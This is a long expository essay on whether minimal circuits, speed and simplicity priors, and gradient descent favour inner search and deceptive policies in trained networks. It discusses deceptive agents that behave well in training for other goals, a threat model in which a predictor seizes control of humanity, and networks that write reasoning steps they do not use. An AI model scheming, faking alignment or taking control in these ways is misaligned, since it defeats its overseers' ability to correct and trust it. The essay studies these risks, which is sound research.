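Hubinger replied to Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The reply concerns circuits that learn while they run. For example, a task might consist of some labeled pictures and one unlabeled picture to classify. A circuit could handle many such tasks by training a small model on the labeled pictures each time and then using it. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

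1. Take a varied set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average score of at least $B$ works by learning. On each task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it.
2. Suppose that on at least one of the tasks it finds a deceptive policy, meaning one that generalizes in a harmful way in some situation.
3. Combine all the tasks into one. Each episode starts by choosing one of the original tasks at random and then follows that task's rules to the end.
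4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score on the original tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest one that scores at least $B$.
5. This circuit runs the deceptive policy whenever the relevant task comes up. The combined task is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

Christiano's intuition fails here because the circuit is minimized as a whole, and the fastest way to search for a policy does not necessarily find the fastest policy. For example, the inner search might select policies with short descriptions, and such a policy can contain instrumental reasoning that a minimal circuit would not contain.

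A commenter noted that the proof uses no properties of deception, so it would work equally well for any other behavior, such as a preference for moving the queen in chess. It depends mainly on the assumptions that learning is the way to handle some varied set of tasks that takes the least computation, and that learning sometimes finds a harmful policy. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general and said that the story about search was meant to make these assumptions plausible. Hubinger also cautioned that the example does not carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning systems. One possible remedy would be to restrict the inner search to minimal circuits, but how to do this was an open problem.

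The same thing can happen harmlessly in imitation. Suppose one network has to imitate many game players. Storing the rules takes 300 gates per player, while a routine that infers them from earlier moves takes 30,000 gates, however many players there are. With more than 100 players, the smaller circuit is the one that infers the rules, which is a prediction search over explanations. If a particular player's earlier moves don't reveal the ban on retreats, the routine may settle on "counts pieces" and then simulate a player who retreats.

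### Why not store the answers?

Another commenter found it strange that learning could ever be the fastest approach. People use machine learning for problems such as image recognition because they don't know how to write a direct solution, but a direct solution would be faster if someone could find it. By Christiano's reasoning, a minimal circuit should omit the search as well as the instrumental thinking, and keep only the correct result. In a predictable environment, a lookup table can store the single best sequence of actions instead of an entry for every situation.

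Hubinger answered that in a minimal circuit, the size of a lookup table counts as well as the time each lookup takes. A table would probably be the better solution at first, but it grows with each new task, whereas a learning algorithm does not. Hubinger's example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are too many such functions to store an answer for each, and a method like gradient descent is hard to improve on.

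The commenter conceded that a pure lookup table would be the worse choice if the circuit had to handle infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics rather than run a general search for whatever satisfies an objective. For the game player, the fastest solution would be a direct mapping. The bowl example shows that some tasks favor a general procedure, but human behavior may have much more exploitable structure than arbitrary functions. How much of that behavior a compact set of heuristics can capture is an empirical question.

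*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that favoring both speed and simplicity may be enough to prevent deception, even among networks that search. It compares three agents. An honest agent stores an approximation of the training objective and optimizes it. A simple deceptive agent stores only a very simple aim of its own, so each time it runs, it has to work out both that it should do well in training and what training rewards. A fast deceptive agent stores both objectives, along with a test for whether training is over.

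The fast deceptive agent is slightly longer than the honest one because it has to store the test, and slightly slower because it has to run it, so it loses under any mix of preferences for short descriptions and fast running. The simple deceptive agent has a shorter description than the honest one but needs more time, so the outcome depends on how much extra running time one saved bit is worth. The post's author thought that storing a fact would usually be favored over deriving it again, because deriving it through search means considering several other possibilities. This was only an intuition, and the author invited readers to measure the exchange rate between bits and running time.

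Levin's measure, by contrast, would nearly always favor the simple deceptive agent. If deriving the facts doubles the running time, the measure adds only one bit, so storing them gives a lower total only if they take less than one bit. The argument needs a much stronger penalty on time.

The answer depends heavily on how we weigh computation against parameters. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in a row. If an agent needs ten of those steps to decide that it should do well in training, that takes about 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith assumes that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth of the network's trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. If we compare the percentages, the share of computation used is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved, and Carlsmith's best guess is that speed outweighs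 simplicity.

In Levin's terms, however, 0.1% more computation adds about 0.0014 bits, while a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. Even if the simpler goal saved only one bit, Levin's measure would favor the deceptive agent. Carlsmith also warns that both effects could easily be too small to matter beside the noise from other factors, such as how early developers stop the training.

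### Does search waste a fixed budget?

In his alignment forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), researcher Ivan Vendrov argues that Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument for search holds only if the time and memory used by computation don't matter. Computing an answer instead of storing it saves storage but uses more of both. Programmers often accept this trade because their own time is worth more than the computer's, but short programs can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order.

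Vendrov suggests that deep learning solves a different problem. It adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size computation, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, and looks for the best approximate solution within that limit. Using computation to compare candidates leaves less for a better policy. Vendrov expected the result to look more like a loose bundle of heuristics than a search.

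Suppose a network can evaluate at most 27 positions per move. The prediction search that runs its model three times uses all 27. Emulation uses nine, so it can use the other 18 to improve its predictions, such as by modeling how the player miscounts. The emulating network would then have a lower imitation loss. If the other 18 evaluations could not improve its predictions, the limit would favor neither network, because training that never compares circuits of different sizes does not reward unused computation.

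The argument has limits, several of which Vendrov points out. It applies to procedures that evaluate many candidates, not to all goal-directed behavior. A thermostat steers toward a target temperature without comparing alternatives, and gradient descent might well produce more elaborate systems that do the same. Search could also outperform heuristics where there are no shortcuts to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. Finally, future training methods might restrict how much information a network can store, which would make compact procedures more valuable.

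John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov had in mind the least efficient form of search. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Good methods break the problem into parts and use heuristics to rule out most possibilities early, so they spend very little of their effort listing and rating complete plans.

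He also argued that heuristics can take little compute because one heuristic can serve many goals. One way to find them is to ignore some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line helps you choose which passages to try first. This works for any exit. Similarly, a network that can recognize threatened pieces can use this ability whichever player it is imitating.

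Search also involves smaller searches. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, you can plan the drive to Sacramento, then the drive from there to Seattle. A routine that accepts any start and destination can plan both legs, so it takes less storage than a separate method for each leg. For this reason, Wentworth expected training to favor a routine that can pursue many goals over one with a single built-in goal.

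Part of the disagreement was over what counts as "search". Vendrov answered that people solving problems may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, and did not consider that very search-like. By this standard, a procedure that considers three moves hardly counts as search. Emulating the game player would not meet Wentworth's definition of search either, because the player's procedure can pursue only one goal.

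Wentworth's reply shows that a search doesn't have to waste much computation, but not that a network would use the search to predict the demonstrator. A flexible planning routine could also be part of an emulation if it took the demonstrator's goals and limits as inputs. If it took only the goals, it could become an idealized planner. Wentworth also assumes that training favors compact procedures, which Vendrov doubted.

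### Choosing what to compute

A system with limited computation also has to decide how to use it. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". To give very good answers, it has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its input and choose from an enormous number of possible responses. People use such goals and skills even when they tell someone the time, but they don't notice them.

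Cohen and Hutter adapt Krueger's argument about an optimal planner to imitation. In their version, predicting a person accurately sometimes requires choosing where to direct attention, and these choices have to serve the goal of accurate prediction. Like the planner, the part of the network that makes these choices would then determine that taking control of humanity would serve its goal, and would do so.

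They first reply that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, whereas seizing control makes most sense for long-term ones. Their main objection is that this part of the network, if it favors simple explanations, would have no reason to look for ways to affect the world. It could model its choices as affecting only the computation that leads to the next prediction, or as also affecting the computer and, through it, the rest of the Earth. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because computers are built so that a calculation has no visible outside effect before it finishes. The first model is much simpler, so a learner that favors simple explanations would use it.

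A network that predicts people may already need a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but Cohen and Hutter argue that this model covers only what actually happens. To choose between actions, the network would also need to represent what would happen if it did something else, and connecting those alternatives to its model of the Earth takes extra description. Modeling them would also waste computation, because nothing that happens after the prediction can make the prediction more accurate.

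This is a good reply to the claim about taking control, but it doesn't refute the earlier steps of Yudkowsky's argument. A network could choose what to compute to improve accuracy without representing how its choices affect the outside world, and it would still be doing a form of prediction search. It is less clear whether the network needs to make such choices while it runs. A fixed habit, such as always checking the most recently moved piece first, also directs attention, and training could have produced it because it lowers the loss. The network would then be following a learned pattern, without comparing possible computations by how much each would improve the prediction.

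## How much deliberation fits into a network of fixed depth?

The totals of nine positions for an emulation and 27 for a prediction search don't account for the order of the work. A network of fixed depth can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. So a procedure with a short description and few total operations may still not fit in the network if too many of them must be done in sequence.

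### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers at each token's position. In each layer, a step called attention brings information to each position from other positions, and a second step processes the result. A layer handles all positions in parallel, but it can't start until the previous layer has finished. A transformer with 50 layers therefore works in 50 rounds, whether its input has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer input only adds parallel work to each round.

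This arrangement works well for emulating the player who never retreats. The network has to choose three moves, build the nine positions, count the pieces, find the worst case for each move and pick the best. If each stage takes one layer, the network needs five layers. Evaluating all 900 positions that can follow a move and a reply would also take five layers, but the network would have to be much wider. If a player instead studies 20 moves one at a time, using each result to decide which move to study next, each evaluation has to wait for the one before it. At three layers per evaluation, the network then needs 60 layers.

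### What constant depth rules out

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes such limits by grouping problems according to the circuits that can solve them. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Constant depth means the longest chain of gates does not get longer as the input grows, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can determine whether most of a million inputs are 1.

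*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines $\mathrm{NC}^1$ as the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input length therefore adds only a fixed number of levels. Every problem in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. Most researchers believe $\mathrm{NC}^1$ contains more problems, but nobody has proved it.

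Early results covered transformers with "hard" attention, in which each position reads from only one other position. Constant-depth circuits without threshold gates can simulate these transformers, so they belong to the smaller class $\mathrm{AC}^0$ (*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, 2026). In 2022, William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith showed that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits can simulate transformers whose attention averages over several positions, and Merrill and Sabharwal extended the result to ordinary attention in 2023. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) that this is possible because attention computes a weighted average, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth. The result assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input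 length.

Tracking five cups in a row through a list of shuffles, for example, is probably out of reach. Each shuffle rearranges the cups, and the task is to say where every cup ends up. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for $\mathrm{NC}^1$, so a $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuit for it would yield one for every other problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of every length.

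A related limit concerns directed reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path of one-way connections leads from one point in a graph to another. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) use the fact that this problem is among the hardest in $\mathrm{NL}$, the class of problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it always guesses correctly.

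| Transformer of fixed depth | Task it cannot do at every input length | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision | Say whether a string has an odd number of ones | None |
| Precision growing with the logarithm of input length | Track five cups through a list of shuffles | $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$ |
| Precision growing with the logarithm of input length | Decide directed reachability | $\mathrm{NL} \not\subseteq \mathrm{TC}^0$ |

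The assumption about $\mathrm{NL}$ is the safer of the two. $\mathrm{NL}$ contains $\mathrm{NC}^1$, so the assumption must hold if $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and $\mathrm{NC}^1$ differ, and it could still hold if they are equal.

All these limits concern inputs that keep getting longer. For any fixed input length, a deep enough network can track the cups, and Altabaa and colleagues note that a large enough model may be able to memorize every answer.

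### Do these assumptions still stand?

In the autumn of 2026, AI models refuted several hardness assumptions that researchers had relied on for decades. *The Mathocalypse*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), reported new algorithms for 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers from a list add up to zero, and for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a graph. Both beat running times that researchers had thought essentially optimal. Later that month, Aaronson reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding an unexpectedly fast algorithm for the logic problem 3SAT.

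Those assumptions were about total running time. A faster algorithm isn't necessarily shallower, so the refutations don't settle whether $\mathrm{TC}^0$ equals $\mathrm{NC}^1$. A result described in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* wouldn't settle it either, even if specialists confirm it. In an OpenAI preprint from November, the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an argument that any circuit checking a list of $n$ elements for duplicates needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$. This would be the first bound of its kind to grow faster than the input, but it concerns the number of gates rather than depth, and $\mathrm{TC}^0$ allows far more gates than that.

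The separations still appear to be open in December 2026. In papers from October, Altabaa and colleagues treat $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$ as a conjecture, and Gai and colleagues describe $\mathrm{NL} \not\subseteq \mathrm{TC}^0$ as widely believed. After that autumn, wide belief is weaker evidence than it used to be. But even a refutation would show only that suitable shallow circuits exist, not that a transformer could implement them or that training would find them.

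### The same limit for emulation and search

The depth limit applies to the function from inputs to outputs, whatever procedure computes it. If no network of a given depth can reproduce the demonstrator's answers exactly, then a network of that depth can't do so by emulation, prediction search or direct mapping.

When the demonstrator's reasoning fits in the network, prediction search needs little extra depth. The network can run its model of the player on three candidate moves at once, so examining the 27 positions takes three times the width of an emulation and perhaps one more layer to compare the results. Even that layer may be unnecessary, because the network's last stage already turns action scores into probabilities. A limit on depth therefore disfavors this search much less than a penalty on circuit size does.

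However, a search that contains an exact model of the player needs at least as many layers as the model, so if the model takes 60, the search takes at least 60. A method that rates moves in fewer layers could reduce the depth, but if it were as accurate as the model, the network could use it without a search.

Fixed depth most restricts long chains of dependent steps, which can occur in both emulation and search. A search that proposes an answer, rates it, revises it and rates it again needs additional layers for every revision. Emulating a person who works through a long calculation likewise needs additional layers for each dependent step. A network with too few layers has to approximate, and a good approximation need not resemble either procedure. For example, the network may learn a direct mapping from the problem to the result such calculations usually give.

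### Sixty-four steps in six layers

Reproducing a sequential process doesn't always require sequential computation. If someone shuffles the five cups 64 times, a network that applies one shuffle per layer needs 64 layers.

But two consecutive shuffles can be merged into one. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 has the same effect as a single shuffle that moves the first cup to place 3, the second to place 1 and the third to place 2. The network can work this out without knowing where the cups were beforehand, so it doesn't have to wait for the earlier shuffles. In the first layer it merges the 64 shuffles into 32 pairs. The next layers leave 16 segments, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, which is the effect of the whole list. For $T$ steps, this takes

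$$\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$$

layers: 6 for 64 steps, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

Combining 64 shuffles into one takes 63 merges, whether the network does them in sequence or in a tree. If the network must also compute the arrangement after every shuffle, each position can merge its segment with the one just before it, doubling the segment's length in every layer. This takes 321 merges but still six layers.

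The main drawback of merging is that the network has to describe what a segment does from any starting point. For five cups, this description is a list of five destinations. For a process with a million possible internal states, the list may need a million entries, most of them for states the process never reaches. Merging is therefore practical for processes that have little memory or a structure that keeps the description short, and a person's train of thought may meet neither condition.

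Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate any automaton, and that constant depth is enough for many. An automaton is a process with a finite number of states that updates its state with each symbol it reads. To find the final position of a light switch after 64 presses, for example, a network can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, instead of following the switch through each press. The five cups have no constant-depth shortcut of this kind unless $\mathrm{TC}^0$ equals $\mathrm{NC}^1$.

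Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on a range of automata and found that ordinary training can produce shortcuts, which were brittle on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a network that counts presses might fail on totals that were not in its training data, while the number of presses would not matter for a network that followed the switch one press at a time.

Shortcuts complicate the definition of emulation. A network that merges shuffles can reproduce every arrangement the cups pass through, and it is correct wherever the original process is correct. It has learned the demonstrator's rules, but it doesn't carry out the steps in their original order, and it does much of its work on segments before it has computed their starting arrangements. Keeping the rules matters more than keeping the order for predicting behavior in a new situation, so an exact shortcut is closer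 to emulation, while a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs is closer to a direct mapping.

Training may not find a shallow solution even when one exists. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks, with up to 65,536 examples each. Seventeen of the tasks are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, which makes them possible in principle, but the transformers learned only eight of these. They could do one lookup in a list, but not two or three in a row where each result determines the next lookup. They couldn't even fit their training data when asked whether a string had an odd number of ones. The architecture can express a solution to that task, which suggests that the obstacle is optimization. The transformers also failed, as expected, on directed and undirected reachability, the two tasks that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ probably excludes.

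### Can training find a search?

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* tested this on graphs small enough to fit within the depth limit. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer a list of one-way connections without loops, a start and a goal, and trained it to output the next point on a path to the goal. The labels contained only that point, with no record of a search.

They measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right direction from a dead end. Their main networks had six layers and a width of only 16, took graphs of up to 41 points as input, and trained on 883 million examples.

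The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Randomly generated graphs usually had a look-ahead of one or two, and a network trained on them had low accuracy at a look-ahead of five, even though its training data included such cases. The researchers then built a "balanced" set in which all look-aheads were equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A network trained on this set was almost perfect on every kind of graph tested. When the training set left out look-aheads above 12, the network could still handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger. All these runs used the same loss function, so the data determined whether heuristics worked well enough to keep the network from learning to search.

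To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues took 2,000 inputs and, for each one, changed individual attention weights, noted which changes lowered the score of the chosen answer, and traced the information each important operation used. In the trained networks, the computation on almost all inputs matched an algorithm they named path merging, which their method did not find in an untrained network.

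In path merging, each point stores the set of points it can reach, which at first covers only one step. In each later layer, a point adds the set stored by a point at the edge of its own set, so its range can double from one step to two, then four, eight and so on. Merging shuffles works the same way. The learned version was less regular, because the networks had more layers than they needed and often merged smaller sets than they could have.

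Nobody demonstrated path merging to the network. It searches from every point at once, unlike a person who follows one route and turns back at a dead end. But the experiment can't show whether training favored searching for the goal over searching for the demonstrator's likely answer, because every label was a correct step, so a perfect imitator's answers would be as valid as an ideal planner's.

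The researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks on 236 million examples at each graph size, starting each network from different random values. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger didn't help on graphs of 31 points. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone probably would not produce robust search, but allowed that much larger models or a different training order might.

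That conclusion applies best to a single pass. In the 2026 tests by Altabaa and colleagues, none of five pretrained language models solved directed reachability at the largest size with written reasoning switched off. The networks in the 2024 scaling test also differed mainly in width, which adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

### How far additional layers can see

More depth should help path merging, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves an exact figure for a related algorithm, depth-first search. This algorithm moves to an unvisited neighbor whenever there is one and otherwise backtracks. The transformer records each point it visits and rereads the list before choosing the next.

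One layer can do this only by being very wide. Ma and Sojoudi measure size as the number of attention heads times width times numerical precision. On a dense graph of $N$ points, one layer needs a size that grows with $N^2$, while two layers need only $N \log N$. For 1,000 points, that is a million versus about 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

In the two-layer version, the first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the token for the end of each connection also stores its start. In the second layer, one attention head raises the scores of the current point's neighbors and cancels the scores of those already on the list. Another head gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived, so the network backtracks only when the current point has no unvisited neighbors.

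Further layers let the network check whether a neighbor leads to the goal before moving there. With $k \geq 3$ layers, the look-ahead can be

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 2 for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. If any unvisited neighbor is within $L-1$ steps of the goal, the network moves to one of these, and otherwise it continues the ordinary search. It may still take a longer route than necessary, because the test asks only whether the goal is within range.

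These constructions were made by hand, but Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer search under restrictive conditions. They fixed the first layer and parts of the second in advance, chose suitable starting values, and trained only on relabeled versions of one specially designed graph. Gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then produces a network that searches correctly on every graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, the network eventually chose a valid step in all 64,325 test situations, taken from 300 random graphs.

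This is a clear example of learned emulation, since the network follows the demonstrator's rule on graphs that were not in its training data. But the parts fixed in advance already contained much of the mechanism. The proof shows that gradient descent can complete an emulation of search, but not whether it would learn one rather than an alternative in a network with no such parts.

### Writing the steps down

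A two-layer network can do depth-first search because it writes out its steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for another pass, so a three-layer network that writes 64 tokens works through 192 layers in sequence. It can track the cups by writing their arrangement after every shuffle. With enough written steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation.

*LED* (2026), a paper on language models that revise their own output, notes that a transformer is still in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if it writes only a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Gai and colleagues show that a circuit can check every possible transcript in parallel because there are so few. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the network writes 20 symbols, each 0 or 1, there are about a million possible transcripts, roughly the square of the input length. Checking whether a valid one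 ends in "yes" adds only two levels of depth.

Writing out the steps also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn. When Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue the written record of a depth-first search, three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but larger graphs still took more training. Larger networks needed fewer examples but used more computation in total.

### Training on the demonstrator's steps

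Ordinary imitation data contain only the demonstrator's answers. If the demonstrator is a program, developers can also record its intermediate steps and train the network to imitate them. Sherry Yang and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as "procedure cloning". Their networks learned to output the expert's intermediate computations, such as the steps of a search through a maze, before outputting its action. In navigation, robot manipulation and games, these networks generalized better to new situations than networks trained on the actions alone.

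Later training sometimes led a model away from the demonstrator's procedure. In *Beyond A\**, Lucas Lehnert and colleagues (2024) first trained a transformer to reproduce records of A\*, a standard search algorithm that expands the most promising option first. They then trained it on its own shorter solutions, which rewarded departing from A\*, until it solved new puzzles with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original program.

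Gai and colleagues tested how much of a search a network can learn to do itself. They wrote a program that called a small transformer many times and used its answers to search or backtrack. The transformer and the program together were the teacher, and a student network learned from written records of the teacher's runs. The teacher resembles the demonstrator in amplification, who is a person consulting many copies of a model.

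On bracket-matching problems and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, students the same size as the teacher's transformer performed well below the teacher. More records, longer training and different record formats didn't bring them up to its level. Larger students matched the teacher and eventually did better. A same-size student could match a simpler teacher that just deleted a fixed number of tokens after each error, at least on familiar kinds of input. In competition mathematics, a teacher that called a model with 1.7 billion parameters 85 times reached 43.6% accuracy. A student of the same size as that model leveled off near 36%, while one with 4 billion parameters matched the teacher.

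Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to a limit on what the student can represent. They prove that, if $\mathrm{NL} \not\subseteq \mathrm{TC}^0$, such a limit exists for deciding whether one node in a directed graph can be reached from another. A program can explore the graph by querying a simple model about one connection at a time, but under that assumption no fixed-depth student can decide reachability in a single pass. But the proof covers students that write only a logarithmic number of steps, and the students in the experiments wrote much longer records, so it can't explain the whole gap.

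The content of the records suggests another reason. One of the teachers used a verifier to estimate the base model's chance of finishing the problem from each point, then used these estimates to decide when to backtrack. The records included the estimates. A student working without the verifier has to produce each estimate in one pass, although it summarizes the outcomes of many possible continuations. Finding the result of a step can therefore take much more computation than the student performs while writing it down.

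Writing out every step works better when each step is small. In another experiment, Gai and colleagues used a three-layer transformer to simplify arithmetic expressions that took 20 operations to evaluate. They trained it to write only the first part of the sequence of operations and varied the length of that part. Without a search program around it, the network had low accuracy when it wrote few steps. Its accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps, and then matched that of the network with the search program.

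### Using the steps or only producing them

When the records include intermediate steps, the loss can distinguish the two versions of the player with fewer examples. Suppose the game player's records now list the three moves considered in each position, and that 6 of the 30 legal moves are retreats. A version without the ban, picking three moves at random from all 30, would produce any particular list without retreats with probability 1 in 4,060. With the ban, it picks from 24 moves, and the probability is 1 in 2,024. Each list therefore takes about one more bit to encode without the ban. If leaving out the ban saves 15 bits of description, 15 positions cancel the saving, compared with 300 when the records contained only the final moves. A retreat need not have been the best move in any of these positions.

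Training on written steps can therefore count strongly against an idealized planner if the steps show the demonstrator's limits. It does less to distinguish emulation from prediction search, because each step is another output that the network could choose by predicting what this player would probably write next. The original question therefore applies to each step, although smaller steps leave less room for an elaborate search.

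The network might also write the steps without using them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on records of A\* and used a program to check the steps the transformers wrote. The transformers often reached correct solutions after writing invalid steps. Other transformers, trained on records from unrelated problems, solved about as many problems and sometimes generalized better. The steps these other transformers wrote looked like an execution of A\* but clearly were not one, yet the transformers still did better than those trained on solutions alone.

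Editing the written steps is a more direct test. In the game player's original calculation, B is the best move because its worst case is −1, against −2 for A and −3 for C. If we change B's written worst case to −4 before the network chooses, a network that relies on those steps should switch to A. If it still plays B, it probably worked out the move separately. The loss doesn't rule this out, because the player's whole calculation fits into one pass and both methods give the same records.

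Limited depth makes this kind of bypass harder when the calculation is long. If a network correctly solves problems that need more sequential steps than one pass allows, it must be using what it writes, though it might use the tokens differently from the demonstrator. Human demonstrators also leave incomplete records, because they write down only some of their thoughts and sometimes justify a decision they reached in another way. A network trained on these records learns to produce them, and has to fill in the missing reasoning by whatever method lowers the loss.

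## Which of these preferences does gradient descent have?

Comparing description lengths and circuit sizes helps predict what a network learns only if training favors short descriptions or small circuits. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that it does. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they respond to the argument that training will probably produce schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training for the sake of other goals. The argument is that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behavior. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalize. But a network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that gets those 992 right fails on the others.

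Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for errors on held-out data and obtained "poisoned" networks, which fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such solutions, so it must have a strong preference of some kind.

Belrose argued in the essay's discussion that gradient descent's preference can't be among programs or circuits of different lengths. Deep learning adjusts the parameters of an "arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime", so in Belrose's view simplicity priors, speed priors and circuit priors don't apply.

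Hubinger replied that the argument about addition relies on counting functions when it should rely on counting algorithms or parameter settings, and that many more of these implement a simple function than a complex one. Hubinger also thought the theory was easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size. A shorter procedure leaves more bits free and therefore appears in more programs of that size, as in the derivation of the simplicity prior.

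This works because a program can ignore its leftover bits. Whether a network can similarly ignore some of its parameters is an empirical question. Hubinger was open to counting parameter settings directly but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it effectively, and expected more from experiments than from theory.

Belrose and Pope also object to the word "simple". If it means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes", it is another word for "likely", and we can't judge by intuition which procedure is simpler. Carlsmith likewise finds that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it. Three more precise measures are the share of parameter space that produces a given function, the size of the weights, and the effective number of parameters.

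### How much of parameter space a function fills

A network computes some function even before training, when its parameters are chosen at random. The probability of getting a function $f$ this way, $P(f)$, is the share of parameter space that produces $f$. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) argued that this share should be larger for simple functions under certain conditions. There must be many more parameter settings than functions, and the rule that turns parameters into functions must be simple and nonlinear. The rule also must not scramble its input as a pseudorandom number generator does, which they considered the least understood condition.

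Vendrov gave an example without this bias in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. If the network is a single square matrix, some simple behaviors each fill more space than any complex one, but a random matrix almost never produces one of these simple behaviors. This network is linear, so it doesn't meet one of the conditions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested what happens when the bias gets weaker. Their networks, ten layers deep and 40 units wide, took seven binary inputs and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. In 100 million random parameter settings, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity $K$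 rose:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

The researchers weakened this bias by drawing larger initial weights. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with small initial weights generalized much better than those with large ones. Networks with large initial weights still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but this wasn't enough to generalize as well, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

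With the strong bias, the networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. This supports part of Krueger's worry, since an imitator with the same bias would tend to omit any of the demonstrator's rules that the data don't require. But the compression method only detects regularities in a list of outputs, so it can rate a function as complex even if a short program computes it. Also, the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained couldn't learn to check whether a string has an odd number of ones, even though a very short program can do it.

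Parameter volume predicts the result of training only if gradient descent chooses among low-loss solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Some evidence suggests it does. Mingard and colleagues found that trained networks arrived at particular functions about as often as random sampling would. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random parameters until a network fit the training data, and found that these networks generalized much like trained ones. Finding networks by random draws is practical only for very simple tasks.

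For larger networks, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network where its behavior hardly changes. In a test on a small image classifier and a poisoned version of it, the poisoned network had the smaller volume by the end of training, as the theory predicts for a solution that generalizes badly.

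They interpret the negative logarithm of the volume as a description length, so Belrose's later work connects parameter space to the theories Belrose had rejected. The descriptions are long, however. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. The true length is probably shorter because the method tends to underestimate volume.

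Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample solutions exactly in proportion to volume. They consider it more plausible that volume determines which broad region training ends up in, while the optimizer's details determine where in that region it stops.

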